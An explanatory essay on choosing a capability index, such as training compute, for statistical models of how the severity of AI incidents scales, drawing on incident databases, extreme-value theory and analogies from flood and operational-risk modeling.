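# Choosing a capability index for modeling how AI incident severity scales

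## AI incident severity, heavy tails and models that change over time

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system contributes to harm, such as when a self-driving car kills a pedestrian or a faulty trading program ruins the firm that runs it. The severity of an incident is the size of that harm, measured in deaths, money or points on a rating scale. Insurers, regulators and developers of AI systems have reason to ask how severe the worst incidents could get. Statisticians usually fit a probability distribution to past events and use it to estimate the chance of a larger one. That estimate is reliable only if the process that produced the past events stays the same, but AI systems are changing while the record of incidents is still short. One way to address this is to let the distribution change with a capability index, which is any number that summarizes how advanced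 AI systems are.

### Incident databases and severity scales

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential danger. Researchers commonly draw on three public repositories: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies). *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that each repository has its own definition. AIAAIC's definition covers only events that become public.

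The cleanest record of severity is an amount, such as the money lost. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, cites Knight Capital's automated-trading failure as an example of a large financial loss. It cost the firm more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Many incident reports contain no such figure. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) describe the severity information in incident repositories as often noisy or unavailable, which is why many repositories use ordinal ratings instead (ordered labels such as minor, moderate and severe).

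The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies ratings of this kind to the incidents in the AI Incident Database. Its scale, described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, has 13 categories of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy, each with five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. Ten of the categories come from *Adding structure to AI Harm*, a framework in which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) deferred severity to a later version. The tracker's team added the other three categories and the criteria for the levels.

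A language model assigns the ratings. Mylius (2025) described an early version of the classifier in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. One call to the model summarizes the reports of an incident and lists the harms in them. A second call rates the severity of those harms without seeing the commentary in the original reports, which had contributed to wrong ratings. In spot checks, roughly one incident in five had a severity rating one or two points away from a human reader's. According to the tracker's current documentation, the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. However, the supporting article is still forthcoming, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* still lists a systematic validation study as unfinished.

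Even perfectly accurate ratings could not be used directly in a model built for amounts. Giudici and colleagues stress that the step from level 1 to level 2 need not equal the step from level 4 to level 5, and Mylius does not claim that a given level of privacy harm matches the same level of physical harm. Relabeling the five levels 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 would preserve their order, but a model of amounts would then find far more extreme events in the same incidents. The scale also has a ceiling, so an incident a thousand times worse than one rated Catastrophic gets the same rating, and a study of extremes can't tell the two apart.

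Ratings can still sort incidents into those above and those below a chosen level, which is enough for studying how often severe ones occur. Where a level corresponds to a stated range of deaths or dollars, an analyst can also treat the rating as an amount somewhere in that range. But few incidents have the highest rating, so a handful of misratings would change the results. In an export of the tracker's data from June 2026, Giudici and colleagues found that 1,166 of 1,498 incidents were rated 1 for direct financial harm and only 10 were rated 5. Many of the 1,166 may have involved no financial loss, since the tracker's lowest level includes incidents with no reported harm of the type in question.

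A different scale on the AI Incident Database mixes harm with near misses. Its "Severe" level includes incidents in which a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed". A model of severity has to separate deaths from near misses, though a safety engineer may well want to treat them alike.

How incidents get into the record matters as much as how people rate them. Reporting is voluntary, and most database entries began as news stories. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that such sources over-represent acute, dramatic events in English-language reports and under-represent slow or diffuse harm. California offers a rare check, because companies that test autonomous vehicles on its public roads must report every collision within ten days. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*,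 Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared those mandatory reports with the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The database had at most 4 autonomous-vehicle incidents in any month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, or 0.199 after allowing for late reporting.

For a study of severity, the reason collisions are missing matters more than their absence. The share of incidents that journalists cover seems likely to keep rising with severity well into the range of serious incidents, which would make extreme events look more common, relative to serious ones, than they are. If journalists instead passed over only the small events, a model of the large ones would not be affected. Press interest in AI also varies from year to year, and a change in what editors choose to cover can look like a change in severity.

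One entry also does not always stand for one event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide. For 2025 they found 12, which a language model estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 cases in total, because some entries were composites that drew on statements about large groups of users. Measuring severity by the number of people affected would therefore show an enormous jump between the two years, nearly all of it due to how the database bundles cases.

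### Heavy tails and the generalized Pareto distribution

Actuaries split the total loss over a period into the number of events and the size of each. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from this form in modeling frontier AI risk, with the total loss up to time t written as the sum of N(t) separate losses Z. Severity refers only to the size of the individual losses Z. Total harm can rise from one year to the next because more incidents happen, for instance through wider use, even if none is worse than before.

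In the simplest case that Carpenter and colleagues give, each loss follows an exponential distribution. The probability of exceeding a given loss then falls by the same fraction with each additional million dollars, so very large losses are almost impossible. A distribution has a heavy tail when very large events are far more likely than that. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, explains that with a sufficiently heavy tail, a single loss can be far larger than all of an insurer's other losses combined, and selling more policies increases exposure to catastrophe faster than it increases the premiums available to cover one.

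It is not settled whether AI losses have such a tail. The same paper warns only that their distribution "could become heavy-tailed" if little effort goes into controlling extreme risks. Cyber insurance, a related field, has better data. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) starts with a dataset of 24 cyber catastrophes over 30 years, each costing at least $1 billion, and compares them with smaller events from insurance claims of 2020 to 2024, using the number of victims as a proxy for the loss. A power law, the textbook heavy-tailed distribution, was statistically plausible, with each tenfold increase in size making an event only five to seven times less likely.

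To study the tail by itself, an analyst chooses a cut-off and keeps only the incidents above it, which are the threshold exceedances. The choice is a compromise. Slater, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Nonstationary weather and water extremes*, advise a threshold high enough to describe a meaningful extreme and low enough to leave an adequate sample. The standard model for the amounts by which exceedances pass the threshold is the generalized Pareto distribution. It gives the probability that the excess is larger than some amount y as

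P(excess above y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale parameter σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape parameter ξ sets how slowly the tail thins out, with a larger ξ giving a heavier tail. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes the exponential distribution. When ξ reaches 1, the average excess becomes infinite, so in practice the average doesn't stabilize as the record grows. A theorem from the 1970s supports using this model. It shows that, for a broad class of distributions, the excesses over a threshold approach this form as the threshold rises, whatever happens below it.

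Suppose the threshold is $1 million, σ is also $1 million and ξ is 0.5. These values are illustrative, not estimates from AI incidents. A $100 million incident exceeds the threshold by $99 million, so y/σ is 99. The bracket is then 1 + 0.5 × 99 = 50.5, and raising it to the power −2 gives about 1/2,550. The model therefore predicts that about one in 2,550 incidents costing more than $1 million will cost more than $100 million.

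The table repeats the calculation for other amounts and other values of ξ, keeping the threshold and σ at $1 million. Henderson and colleagues found a power law for cyber losses that corresponds to a ξ of roughly 1.2 to 1.4, so the last column approximates a tail like theirs.

| Loss | Exponential (ξ = 0) | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $10 million | 1 in 8,100 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 8 |
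| Above $100 million | 1 in 10^43 | 1 in 2,550 | 1 in 54 |
| Above $1 billion | effectively never | 1 in 250,500 | 1 in 368 |

Raising ξ from 0.5 to 1.2 makes a loss above $10 million about four times as likely and a loss above $100 million about 47 times as likely. Most of the data lie at the lower end, where different values of ξ are hardest to tell apart, so estimating ξ well requires many exceedances.

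### Stationarity

So far σ and ξ have been fixed, which assumes that the process is stationary. Slater and colleagues define a stationary process as one whose statistical properties do not shift over time. Water engineers long relied on this assumption. For example, they estimated the flood size that a river has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding in any year, and designed dams and levees around it.

In 2008, a group of hydrologists declared that stationarity was dead, and Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) answered critics of that claim in *On critiques of “Stationarity is dead”*. Stationarity here means that every year's flood comes from the same distribution, so each further year of measurements sharpens the estimate. A warming climate changes the distribution, since warmer air carries more moisture and alters where and how hard the rain falls. Old measurements then describe how the river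 used to behave, and collecting more of them does not help. Engineers need a non-stationary model, one whose parameters change with time or with some measured quantity.

The critics were right that non-stationary models have drawbacks. Lins and Cohn (2011), in *Stationarity*, argued that a simple model with well-understood flaws may be better than a sophisticated one whose correspondence to reality is uncertain. Slater and colleagues add that a non-stationary model can increase uncertainty when the record is short, and they consider such models useful mainly when there is good reason to suspect a plausible and predictable driver of change.

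The record of AI incidents is very short, and growing capability is an obvious reason to expect severity to change. The first three entries in the AI Incident Database, from 2015 and 2018, concern harm to children, to warehouse workers, and to the passengers and crew of an aircraft, and all predate the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The systems behind those incidents are unlikely to set the limits for what present systems can do. Carpenter and colleagues call the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. The record also shows some signs of change. Abraham and colleagues adjusted the number of deepfake incidents for media attention and the availability of the tools, and found a sharp upward break in frequency in March 2022, with no return to the earlier level in the following 43 months. On severity, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that incidents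 per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses from single incidents appear to be rising. Its evidence for larger losses includes wrongful-death lawsuits and the abilities of the AI developer Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which is suggestive but much weaker evidence than a fitted distribution.

Carpenter and colleagues would supplement the record with invented catastrophes priced by insurance underwriters. A capability index keeps the analysis closer to observed losses. It serves as a covariate, a measured quantity on which a model's parameters depend, so σ or ξ can differ between the systems of 2018 and those of 2026. A flood model might use global temperature as its covariate. For AI, the candidates include the computation used to train a system, its combined score on many benchmarks, the length of the tasks it can complete and its autonomy. The scale of deployment is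 a rival explanation for changes in severity. Abraham and colleagues used Google search interest as a covariate in their model of deepfake counts, to separate publicity from a real rise. No published model appears to use a measure of AI progress as a covariate for the severity of AI incidents.

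## How an index enters a severity model and how to judge it

A capability index x can affect the rate at which incidents exceed the threshold, the scale parameter σ, or the shape parameter ξ. Which one it affects makes a large difference to the predicted chance of an extreme loss.

### Rate, scale and shape

The rate λ is the expected number of threshold exceedances in a year. The usual equations for the rate and the scale are

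λ(x) = exp(c + dx)

σ(x) = exp(a + bx)

The exponential function keeps both quantities positive and makes the coefficients easy to interpret. Each additional unit of x multiplies σ by e^b, so σ doubles with every unit if b is 0.69. If b is zero, the index has no effect on the scale. The shape parameter can also vary with x, as in ξ(x) = g + hx, or stay constant.

Using an index as x gives a different model from using its logarithm. If x is the amount of training computation, σ grows by the same factor with every fixed addition of computation, whereas if x is the logarithm of that amount, σ grows by the same factor with every tenfold increase. Lu, Lee and Doss-Gollin (2025) used the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration as the covariate in *Bayesian Spatiotemporal Nonstationary Model Quantifies Robust Increases in Daily Extreme Rainfall*.

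In the earlier example, with the threshold and σ at $1 million and ξ at 0.5, about one in 2,550 exceedances costs more than $100 million. Now suppose the index rises by one unit.

If the rise doubles the rate, twice as many incidents cost more than $1 million and twice as many cost more than $100 million, but the severity of each still follows the same distribution. If the rise doubles σ instead, the $99 million excess is 49.5 times σ, so the bracket in the generalized Pareto formula falls from 50.5 to 25.75. The chance of exceeding $100 million becomes about 1 in 663, which is 3.8 times the original chance. If the rise moves ξ from 0.5 to 0.7 and leaves σ unchanged, the bracket is 1 + 0.7 × 99 = 70.3 and the power is −1/0.7. The chance becomes about 1 in 435, which is 5.9 times the original.

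At other loss sizes the comparison comes out differently:

| Loss | Chance before the rise | Multiplied by, if σ doubles | Multiplied by, if ξ rises to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $2 million | 1 in 2.25 | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| Above $10 million | 1 in 30 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Above $100 million | 1 in 2,550 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Above $1 billion | 1 in 250,500 | 4.0 | 21.6 |

In this example, doubling σ raises the chance at most fourfold, however large the loss, while the effect of a larger ξ increases without limit as the loss grows.

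Effects on the shape parameter ξ are the hardest to estimate, because ξ hardly matters near the threshold, where most of the data lie. Before the rise, half of all exceedances cost less than $1.83 million. Raising ξ to 0.7 increases that median only to $1.89 million, while doubling σ increases it to $2.66 million. By the usual large-sample formulas, an analyst comparing incidents from before and after the rise would need about 50 exceedances in each period for the change in σ to be at least twice its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance), and more than 500 in each period for the change in ξ.

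Statisticians in other fields have also found it hard to estimate how covariates affect the shape parameter ξ. Barlow, Mackay and colleagues (2022), in *A penalised piecewise-linear model for non-stationary extreme value analysis*, studied 5,388 storm peaks in the North Sea and let every parameter vary with season and wave direction. They call the shape's dependence on covariates the "most problematic" to quantify, and expect that a constant shape will often be adequate. Hambuckers, Groll and Kneib (2018), in *Understanding the Economic Determinants of the Severity of Operational Losses*, simulated losses, so they knew which variables mattered, and checked how often their preferred method selected those variables. It selected the ones acting on σ every time, and the ones acting on ξ between 46.5 and 99.8 percent of the time, depending on the number of losses and of candidate variables. The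 comparison isn't quite even, because the effects they built into ξ were also smaller.

Many analysts therefore hold ξ constant, as Lu and colleagues do. Some evidence suggests this can be right even when the climate is clearly changing. *Non-stationary time series attribution for heatwaves over Europe* (Meurer, Buschow and colleagues, 2026) found a general shift toward higher temperatures but no reliable change in the shape of the distribution. But no physical theory implies that AI losses behave like heatwaves. If ξ does rise with capability, a model that holds it fixed will absorb part of the change into σ and understate the chance of the very largest losses. An analyst who fixes ξ for lack of data should at least show the predictions for a somewhat larger ξ as well.

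### Changes in reporting and in the threshold

Models of this form already exist for operational losses, which firms suffer through fraud, human error, failed systems and external events. *An Extreme Value Approach for Modeling Operational Risk Losses Depending on Covariates* (Chavez-Demoulin, Embrechts and Hofert, 2016) lets the rate, scale and shape all depend on covariates and fits the model to losses collected from public media. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) models losses from cyber incidents and similarly gives each parameter of the generalized Pareto distribution its own equation.

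The operational-risk data had much in common with AI incident records. In an earlier talk on the same work, Hofert (2014) described 1,387 events since 1980, almost a third of which had no loss amount. The number of events grew over the years, probably because reporting changed. Setting the threshold at the median loss of about £11 million left about 475 losses, and the sample was too small for a much higher threshold.

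In the model the researchers selected, the rate and scale varied with both time and line of business, such as retail banking or asset management, while the shape, ξ, varied only with line of business. This suggests allowing for differences in ξ between types of AI incident before testing whether ξ changes with capability. Otherwise a change in the mix of incidents can look like a change in severity. The trade magazine Voice&Data (2026) reported an analysis by Cybernews in which deepfakes accounted for 179 of the 346 incidents the AI Incident Database recorded for 2025. The individual scams it describes cost their victims between $15,000 and about £500,000. If such scams make up a growing share of the record, the typical loss could fall even while every other type of incident gets worse.

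The rate needs its own equation even when an analyst cares only about severity. In Hofert's model, the likelihood (the function that measures how well a set of parameters fits the data) splits into one part for the rate and another for the sizes of the losses, so an analyst can estimate the two separately. If journalists start covering twice as many incidents of every size above the threshold, λ doubles, but the estimates of σ and ξ stay the same. The analyst can account for such changes by including time in the equation for the rate, and put the capability index in the equation for σ. This doesn't help if journalists start covering more of the small incidents only, because that also changes the sizes in the record.

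A fixed threshold may also become unsuitable. Suppose $1 million once separated the worst 1 percent of AI incidents from the rest, and losses of all sizes then grow until 10 percent of incidents exceed it. The threshold no longer isolates the far tail, where the generalized Pareto distribution is a good approximation. Barlow and colleagues let the threshold vary so that the same share of observations exceeds it under all conditions. Hambuckers and colleagues adjusted bank losses for inflation and set a separate threshold for each type of loss, keeping the largest quarter of each.

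Raising the threshold increases σ by ξ times the amount of the raise, even if the incidents haven't changed. In the running example, moving the threshold from $1 million to $3 million adds 0.5 × $2 million = $1 million to σ, doubling it. An analyst who compares values of σ from different thresholds could mistake the increase for an effect of capability. Comparing the predicted chance of a given loss in dollars avoids the problem, provided the prediction includes the changed chance of passing the threshold.

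### Ratings instead of amounts

Many AI incidents have only a severity rating. For these an ordered-response model can replace the generalized Pareto distribution. It assumes that every incident has an underlying severity that nobody observes directly, and that the rating depends on which of several cut-points this severity has passed. The data determine where the cut-points lie, so the analyst doesn't have to assume that the levels are evenly spaced. In the most common version, the equation is

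odds of a rating above level k = exp(bx − c_k)

The odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability, and c_k is the cut-point between level k and the next. Each one-unit increase in x multiplies the odds of exceeding each level by e^b. Suppose 20 percent of incidents are rated above level 1 and 1 percent reach level 5. If a one-unit increase in x doubles the odds, these shares become 33 percent and 2 percent.

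Using a single b keeps the model simple, but the many mild incidents then largely determine the estimate for the few severe ones. Only 10 incidents in the MIT tracker's export had the highest rating for direct financial harm. If growing capability made ordinary incidents milder and catastrophic ones more common, a shared b would blend the two effects and might show no change. The analyst can give each level a separate b, but the b for level 5 then depends on those 10 incidents. An ordered-response model can show whether severe incidents are becoming a larger share of the record, but it cannot estimate σ or ξ.

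### Which index value belongs to an incident

Incident databases don't include x, which we have so far treated as given, so the analyst has to assign a value to each incident.

The simplest choice is the frontier value, the highest index value of any model available on the date of the incident. It requires only a date and a list of model releases. It assumes that the best available system is a good guide to how much harm AI can do, even in incidents that involve other systems. This may hold where new abilities spread quickly to cheaper products, but it is a poor assumption for a company still running a program from several years earlier.

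Frontier values also contain less information than the number of incidents suggests, because all incidents on a given day share the same value. Hambuckers and colleagues had 10,217 large losses from the Italian bank UniCredit, but their economic covariates changed only once a quarter over 38 quarters, so they had only 38 sets of economic conditions to compare.

The implicated-model value is the index value of the system involved in the incident. Using it assumes that severity depends on what that system can do, which is closer to how most people would explain an incident. However, the system is often hard to identify. According to Voice&Data, most of the 346 incidents from 2025 had no system specified. ChatGPT was named in 35, and Grok, Claude and Gemini were each named in 11. These names identify products, and one product can run on several models with different index values within a year.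 Some systems, such as self-driving cars, have no index value because nobody tests them on benchmarks written for chatbots.

Excluding incidents without a named system would distort the sample. People who have had a long conversation with a chatbot know which one it was, but victims of voice cloning usually can't tell what software was used. Deepfakes accounted for 107 of the 132 fraud cases in the Cybernews analysis, so including only incidents with a named system could leave out much of the financial harm. One remedy is to treat the missing value as uncertain and average over the systems that could plausibly have been involved on the date of the incident.

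A usage-weighted average applies this idea to every incident by averaging the index values of all models in use, weighting each by its share of use. This assumes that systems cause incidents in proportion to how much people use them, and that a heavily used writing assistant is as likely to cause a serious incident, per hour of use, as an agent with access to a bank account. It also requires figures on use by model, which developers seldom publish.

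A less obvious problem is that averaging the index before calculating the risk can understate the risk. Suppose three models have index values of 1, 2 and 3 and account for 30, 60 and 10 percent of use. Let σ be $1 million for the oldest model and double with each unit of the index, with ξ at 0.5. The average index value is 1.8, which gives a chance of about 1 in 866 that an exceedance costs more than $100 million. Calculating the chance separately for each model and then taking the weighted average gives about 1 in 632. The newest model has only a tenth of the use but accounts for 35 percent of the losses above $100 million, which can't be seen from the average index value.

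Hydrologists face the same problem when flood risk depends on rainfall, which varies from year to year. The 2023 preprint of *Modelling non-stationary flood frequency in England and Wales using physical covariates* (Faulkner, Longfield and colleagues) averages flood probabilities over the whole distribution of rainfall instead of calculating one probability for average rainfall. An analyst of AI incidents could do the same with good usage data.

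### A covariate that only rises

The frontier value of an index almost never falls, so the index can be little more than a proxy for time. Jeon, Paciorek and Wehner (2016), in *Quantile-based Bias Correction and Uncertainty Quantification of Extreme Event Attribution Statements*, describe their climate covariate, a smoothed series of global temperatures, as a non-linear proxy for time. Such a proxy can still be useful, because a measured quantity may follow the true pace of change better than a linear time trend does. But whether the index adds any information beyond the date is still an open question.

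The argument for using physical covariates in flood research is that time only stands in for whatever causes floods. JBA Trust's *Non stationarity and flooding workshop Report* (2018) notes that time is not necessarily the best explanatory variable, but urges care when using physical covariates in predictions. Faulkner and colleagues tested this at 375 river gauges with records of 27 to 134 years. For each gauge, they compared 88 models, including some with no covariates, some with only time, some with a physical covariate such as annual rainfall, and some with both. They chose between the models using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes additional parameters.

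Models with a physical covariate were the best at 97 percent of gauges. The best model used only the physical covariate at 61 percent of gauges and added time at 36 percent. Time alone was best at 1 percent. At first sight, this is a strong argument for using a measured driver of AI harm instead of the date.

The result is less encouraging because Faulkner and colleagues had removed the long-term trend from each physical covariate before fitting the models, so the improvement came from differences between wet and dry years. Where the best model included both time and a physical covariate, they also tried the physical covariate alone with its trend left in, but at most of these gauges it did not fit better. Rainfall explained the fluctuations in floods well, but it could not fully account for the trend.

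A model of AI incident severity needs to explain the trend, but a frontier index never falls, and little variation remains once its upward trend is removed, except from the uneven timing of releases. Capability values for the models implicated in incidents vary more around their trend, because on any given day people use old and new systems, and weak and strong ones. An analyst can therefore compare incidents that share a date but differ in capability. This is a good reason to try to identify the systems in at least the severe incidents, which are few and whose details journalists or courts have often examined.

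### Three tests for an index

An index's usefulness depends partly on how well it can be measured. People outside the company that built a system should be able to obtain the system's index value and estimate its error. The values should also go back as far as the incidents do. Faulkner and colleagues had daily rainfall data from 1890 onward, but an AI index built from tests written in 2024 may have no value for the systems in the earliest database entries, from 2015 and 2018. The scale also needs room at the top, because an index at its maximum can't reflect further improvements in systems.

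A forecast also requires future values of the index. Faulkner and colleagues say that replacing time with a physical covariate makes sense for forecasting only if the covariate's trend is easier to predict than the trend in floods. Their example is the spread of towns, which usually goes in one direction and which planners can project under different scenarios. An index of AI progress that nobody can project two years ahead may still help explain past incidents, but it is of little use for forecasting the severity of future ones.

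The index should also be comparable across developers, so that a value of 3 means the same for one company's model as for another's. If a developer measures its own systems under favorable conditions and reports values half a unit too high, then with b at 0.69 the equation would give its incidents a σ about 41 percent too large. If the companies whose values are too high also have the products that appear most often in news reports, the error affects the estimate of b as well. Hambuckers and colleagues avoided differences between firms by studying one bank, and they acknowledge that their conclusions may not apply to others. An analyst could likewise study one AI developer's incidents using that company's internal measurements, but the conclusions may not apply to other developers.

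A missing variable can also undermine comparability. Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues would have liked to include firm size, which may affect both the number and the size of losses, but they had no data on it. If large developers have both the most capable models and the most customers, a capability index will partly measure company size.

The index should also track the causes of large harm. Lu and colleagues hold that a covariate for extreme rainfall should have a causal relationship with it, based on a physical understanding of the process, and not just a good statistical fit. Faulkner and colleagues warn that any quantity with a trend can explain another quantity with a trend, whether or not the two are connected. Hambuckers and colleagues added five series of random numbers to a conventional regression on the bank's losses and repeated this 500 times. In 67 percent of the repetitions,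 at least one of the random series looked statistically significant. Formal methods of choosing between indices can reduce such errors, but they cannot supply a reason to expect an effect.

### From capability to harm

How much harm an AI system causes depends on what it can do, what its operator permits it to do, how widely people use it, and what safeguards stop. Consider an AI agent that pays a company's invoices. Its ability determines whether it can read an invoice and make a transfer, and how often it mistakes a forged invoice for a real one. The company may let it pay up to $10,000 without approval, which limits the loss from any single payment but not from a long series of them. If 50,000 companies use the same agent, there are more chances for ordinary mistakes, and one flaw can affect all of them in the same week. The bank may also block an unusual payment, in which case the agent's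 bad decision loses no money.

Each step can affect a different part of the model. Wider use mainly raises the rate λ, but it can also raise severity when one flaw causes losses at many companies and the record counts them as one incident. Permissions affect severity directly. A strict limit on an agent's total spending caps the direct loss and cuts off the tail. Removing that limit may change both σ and ξ.

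The effect of capability can be positive or negative. A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes, but its owner may trust it with larger sums, and a criminal can do more with it. This would be consistent with *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which reports fewer incidents per unit of use but larger maximum losses. An analyst should therefore not assume that b is positive, or that λ and σ move in the same direction.

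High capability isn't necessary for a large loss either. The trading program behind Knight Capital's loss couldn't hold a conversation or write code, but it could place orders with the firm's money. The program would score very low on any index based on general ability, so the incident would appear in the data as an extreme loss at the bottom of the scale.

The five candidate indices belong at different points in this sequence. Training compute precedes it, as one of the inputs that produce capability. Combined benchmark scores measure what a system can do under test conditions. Task time horizons also measure capability, but in a form closer to unattended work, since they express how long a task a system can complete. Level of autonomy describes what the operator permits, at least when it refers to the system as deployed rather than the most it could do on its own. Scale of deployment describes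 how widely people use the system. The earlier an index falls in the sequence, the more its connection to the harm depends on later steps.

None of the five indices measures safeguards, although evidence from other industries suggests that safeguards affect severity. *Modeling operational risk depending on covariates*, which covers firms in several sectors, found that firms with more internal control weaknesses of certain kinds had larger losses. A comparable covariate for AI might record whether a person had to approve the system's actions, whether the developer had tested its defenses against misuse, or how quickly the operator could shut it down. Incident reports would have to include these details consistently, and entries based on short news stories often won't.

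Leaving safeguards out also changes the meaning of b. Suppose each unit of capability would double σ by itself, but safeguards that developers add over the same period reduce it by 40 percent per unit. The record would then show σ rising by only 20 percent per unit. After three units, the fitted model would put σ at 1.7 times its starting value, but the true figure would be 8 times for a system whose safeguards had failed or been removed.

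Faulkner and colleagues point out that forecasting floods from annual rainfall assumes that rainfall accounts for all future change, although a warmer climate will also alter storm paths and the intensity of individual downpours. Projecting AI incident severity from a capability index similarly assumes that permissions, use and safeguards will keep changing with capability as they did when the data were collected.

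## Training compute

Developers train an AI model by using a very large set of examples to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are mostly additions and multiplications of decimal numbers. Compute measures what went into a system, so its usefulness for studying harm depends on how reliably more compute leads to more capability and more capability leads to greater harm.

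### Estimating compute

An analyst who knows a model's design can estimate compute from its parameters and data. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, a standard language model performs about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. This gives

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, in which case N counts only the parameters in use.

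The other method starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) illustrate this with one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Chips in a real training run fall well short of their maximum speed, partly because they wait for data from each other. If they achieve 40 percent of that speed, 10,000 A100s need about 12 weeks to train the model in the example. An outsider who knows the number of chips and the training dates, but can only place the share between 30 and 50 percent, would estimate between 6.8 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

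The European Commission (2025) accepts either method in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models and asks developers for an estimate accurate to within 30 percent. For the model above, that allows a range from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. An error of this size matters to a company near a legal threshold of 10^25, but it hardly affects a severity model. According to Heim and Koessler, the compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so 30 percent corresponds to two or three months of growth.

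Disagreement about what to count can matter more than measurement error. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run on general data, because later fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent. The Commission wants developers of the largest models to count nearly all computation that contributed to the models' capabilities. If a developer generates 100 artificial training examples and keeps the best 10, the computation used to generate all 100 counts, unless the examples are public. Failed experiments and safety tests do not count. Analysts who combine figures from several sources have to check that the figures follow the same counting rules.

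### Why the logarithm is the natural scale

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives 10^27 FLOP as the next step on OpenAI's earlier growth path. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, took roughly a millionth of that. Raw FLOP would make a poor covariate over such a wide range. Suppose σ(x) = exp(a + bx), where x is the raw number of operations, and the scale parameter σ doubles when compute rises from 10^25 to 10^26. Then σ increases by only 0.7 percent between 10^23 and 10^24, but by a factor of 1,024 between 10^26 and 10^27. The model would assign nearly the same σ to almost all past systems and predict absurdly large losses for the next generation.

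If x is the base-10 logarithm of compute, every tenfold increase doubles σ. In terms of compute itself, the equation becomes

σ(C) = σ₀ × (C/C₀)^β

where σ₀ is the scale at some reference amount C₀, and β is 0.30 in this example. Fourfold growth a year adds 0.6 units to x annually, so σ would grow by about 52 percent a year. A 30 percent error in C would change the predicted σ by only 8 to 10 percent.

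Scaling laws also give a theoretical reason to prefer the logarithm of compute. Researchers have found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its data, typically follows a power law in compute, so each doubling of compute reduces loss by a similar proportion. But scaling laws describe prediction error, and whether the harm from AI incidents follows compute in the same way is an empirical question.

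### The debate over compute thresholds

The main arguments about compute as a measure of risk come from regulation. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers of such models have extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26.

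Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds as a first filter. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing the model. According to *Recital 112*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, companies also have to allocate the computation in advance. Compute is also hard to manipulate. A company could tune its model to do worse on a particular benchmark, but unless its methods change, it can't cut compute much without making the model less capable.

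Several of these advantages also apply to a severity model. A FLOP is the same unit for every developer, and the scale has no ceiling. Analysts can estimate training compute for systems much older than any current benchmark, which would include at least some of the systems in the earliest incident reports. Developers also plan large training runs and data centers well ahead, so forecasters can use those plans to project future compute.

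In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) accepts that FLOP is a standard unit across hardware but argues that its relationship with risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. Her examples include Aya 23 8B, which outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of the parameters. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. These comparisons exaggerate the difference in compute, because training compute also depends on the amount of training text, and developers often train small recent models on more of it. They still show that better data and training methods can substantially improve performance at a given model size.

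Hooker also points out that image generators and biological models usually need far less compute than language models. This is a serious problem for incident data, since deepfakes made up more than half of the 2025 incidents in the Cybernews analysis. An index based on compute would place many deepfake tools near the bottom of the scale, even if they are used in large frauds. An analyst would need a separate baseline for each kind of system, and then the index could only explain differences within each kind.

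Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's account lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. For example, if each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected the variables, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.51, and compute would explain about a quarter of the variation in risk.

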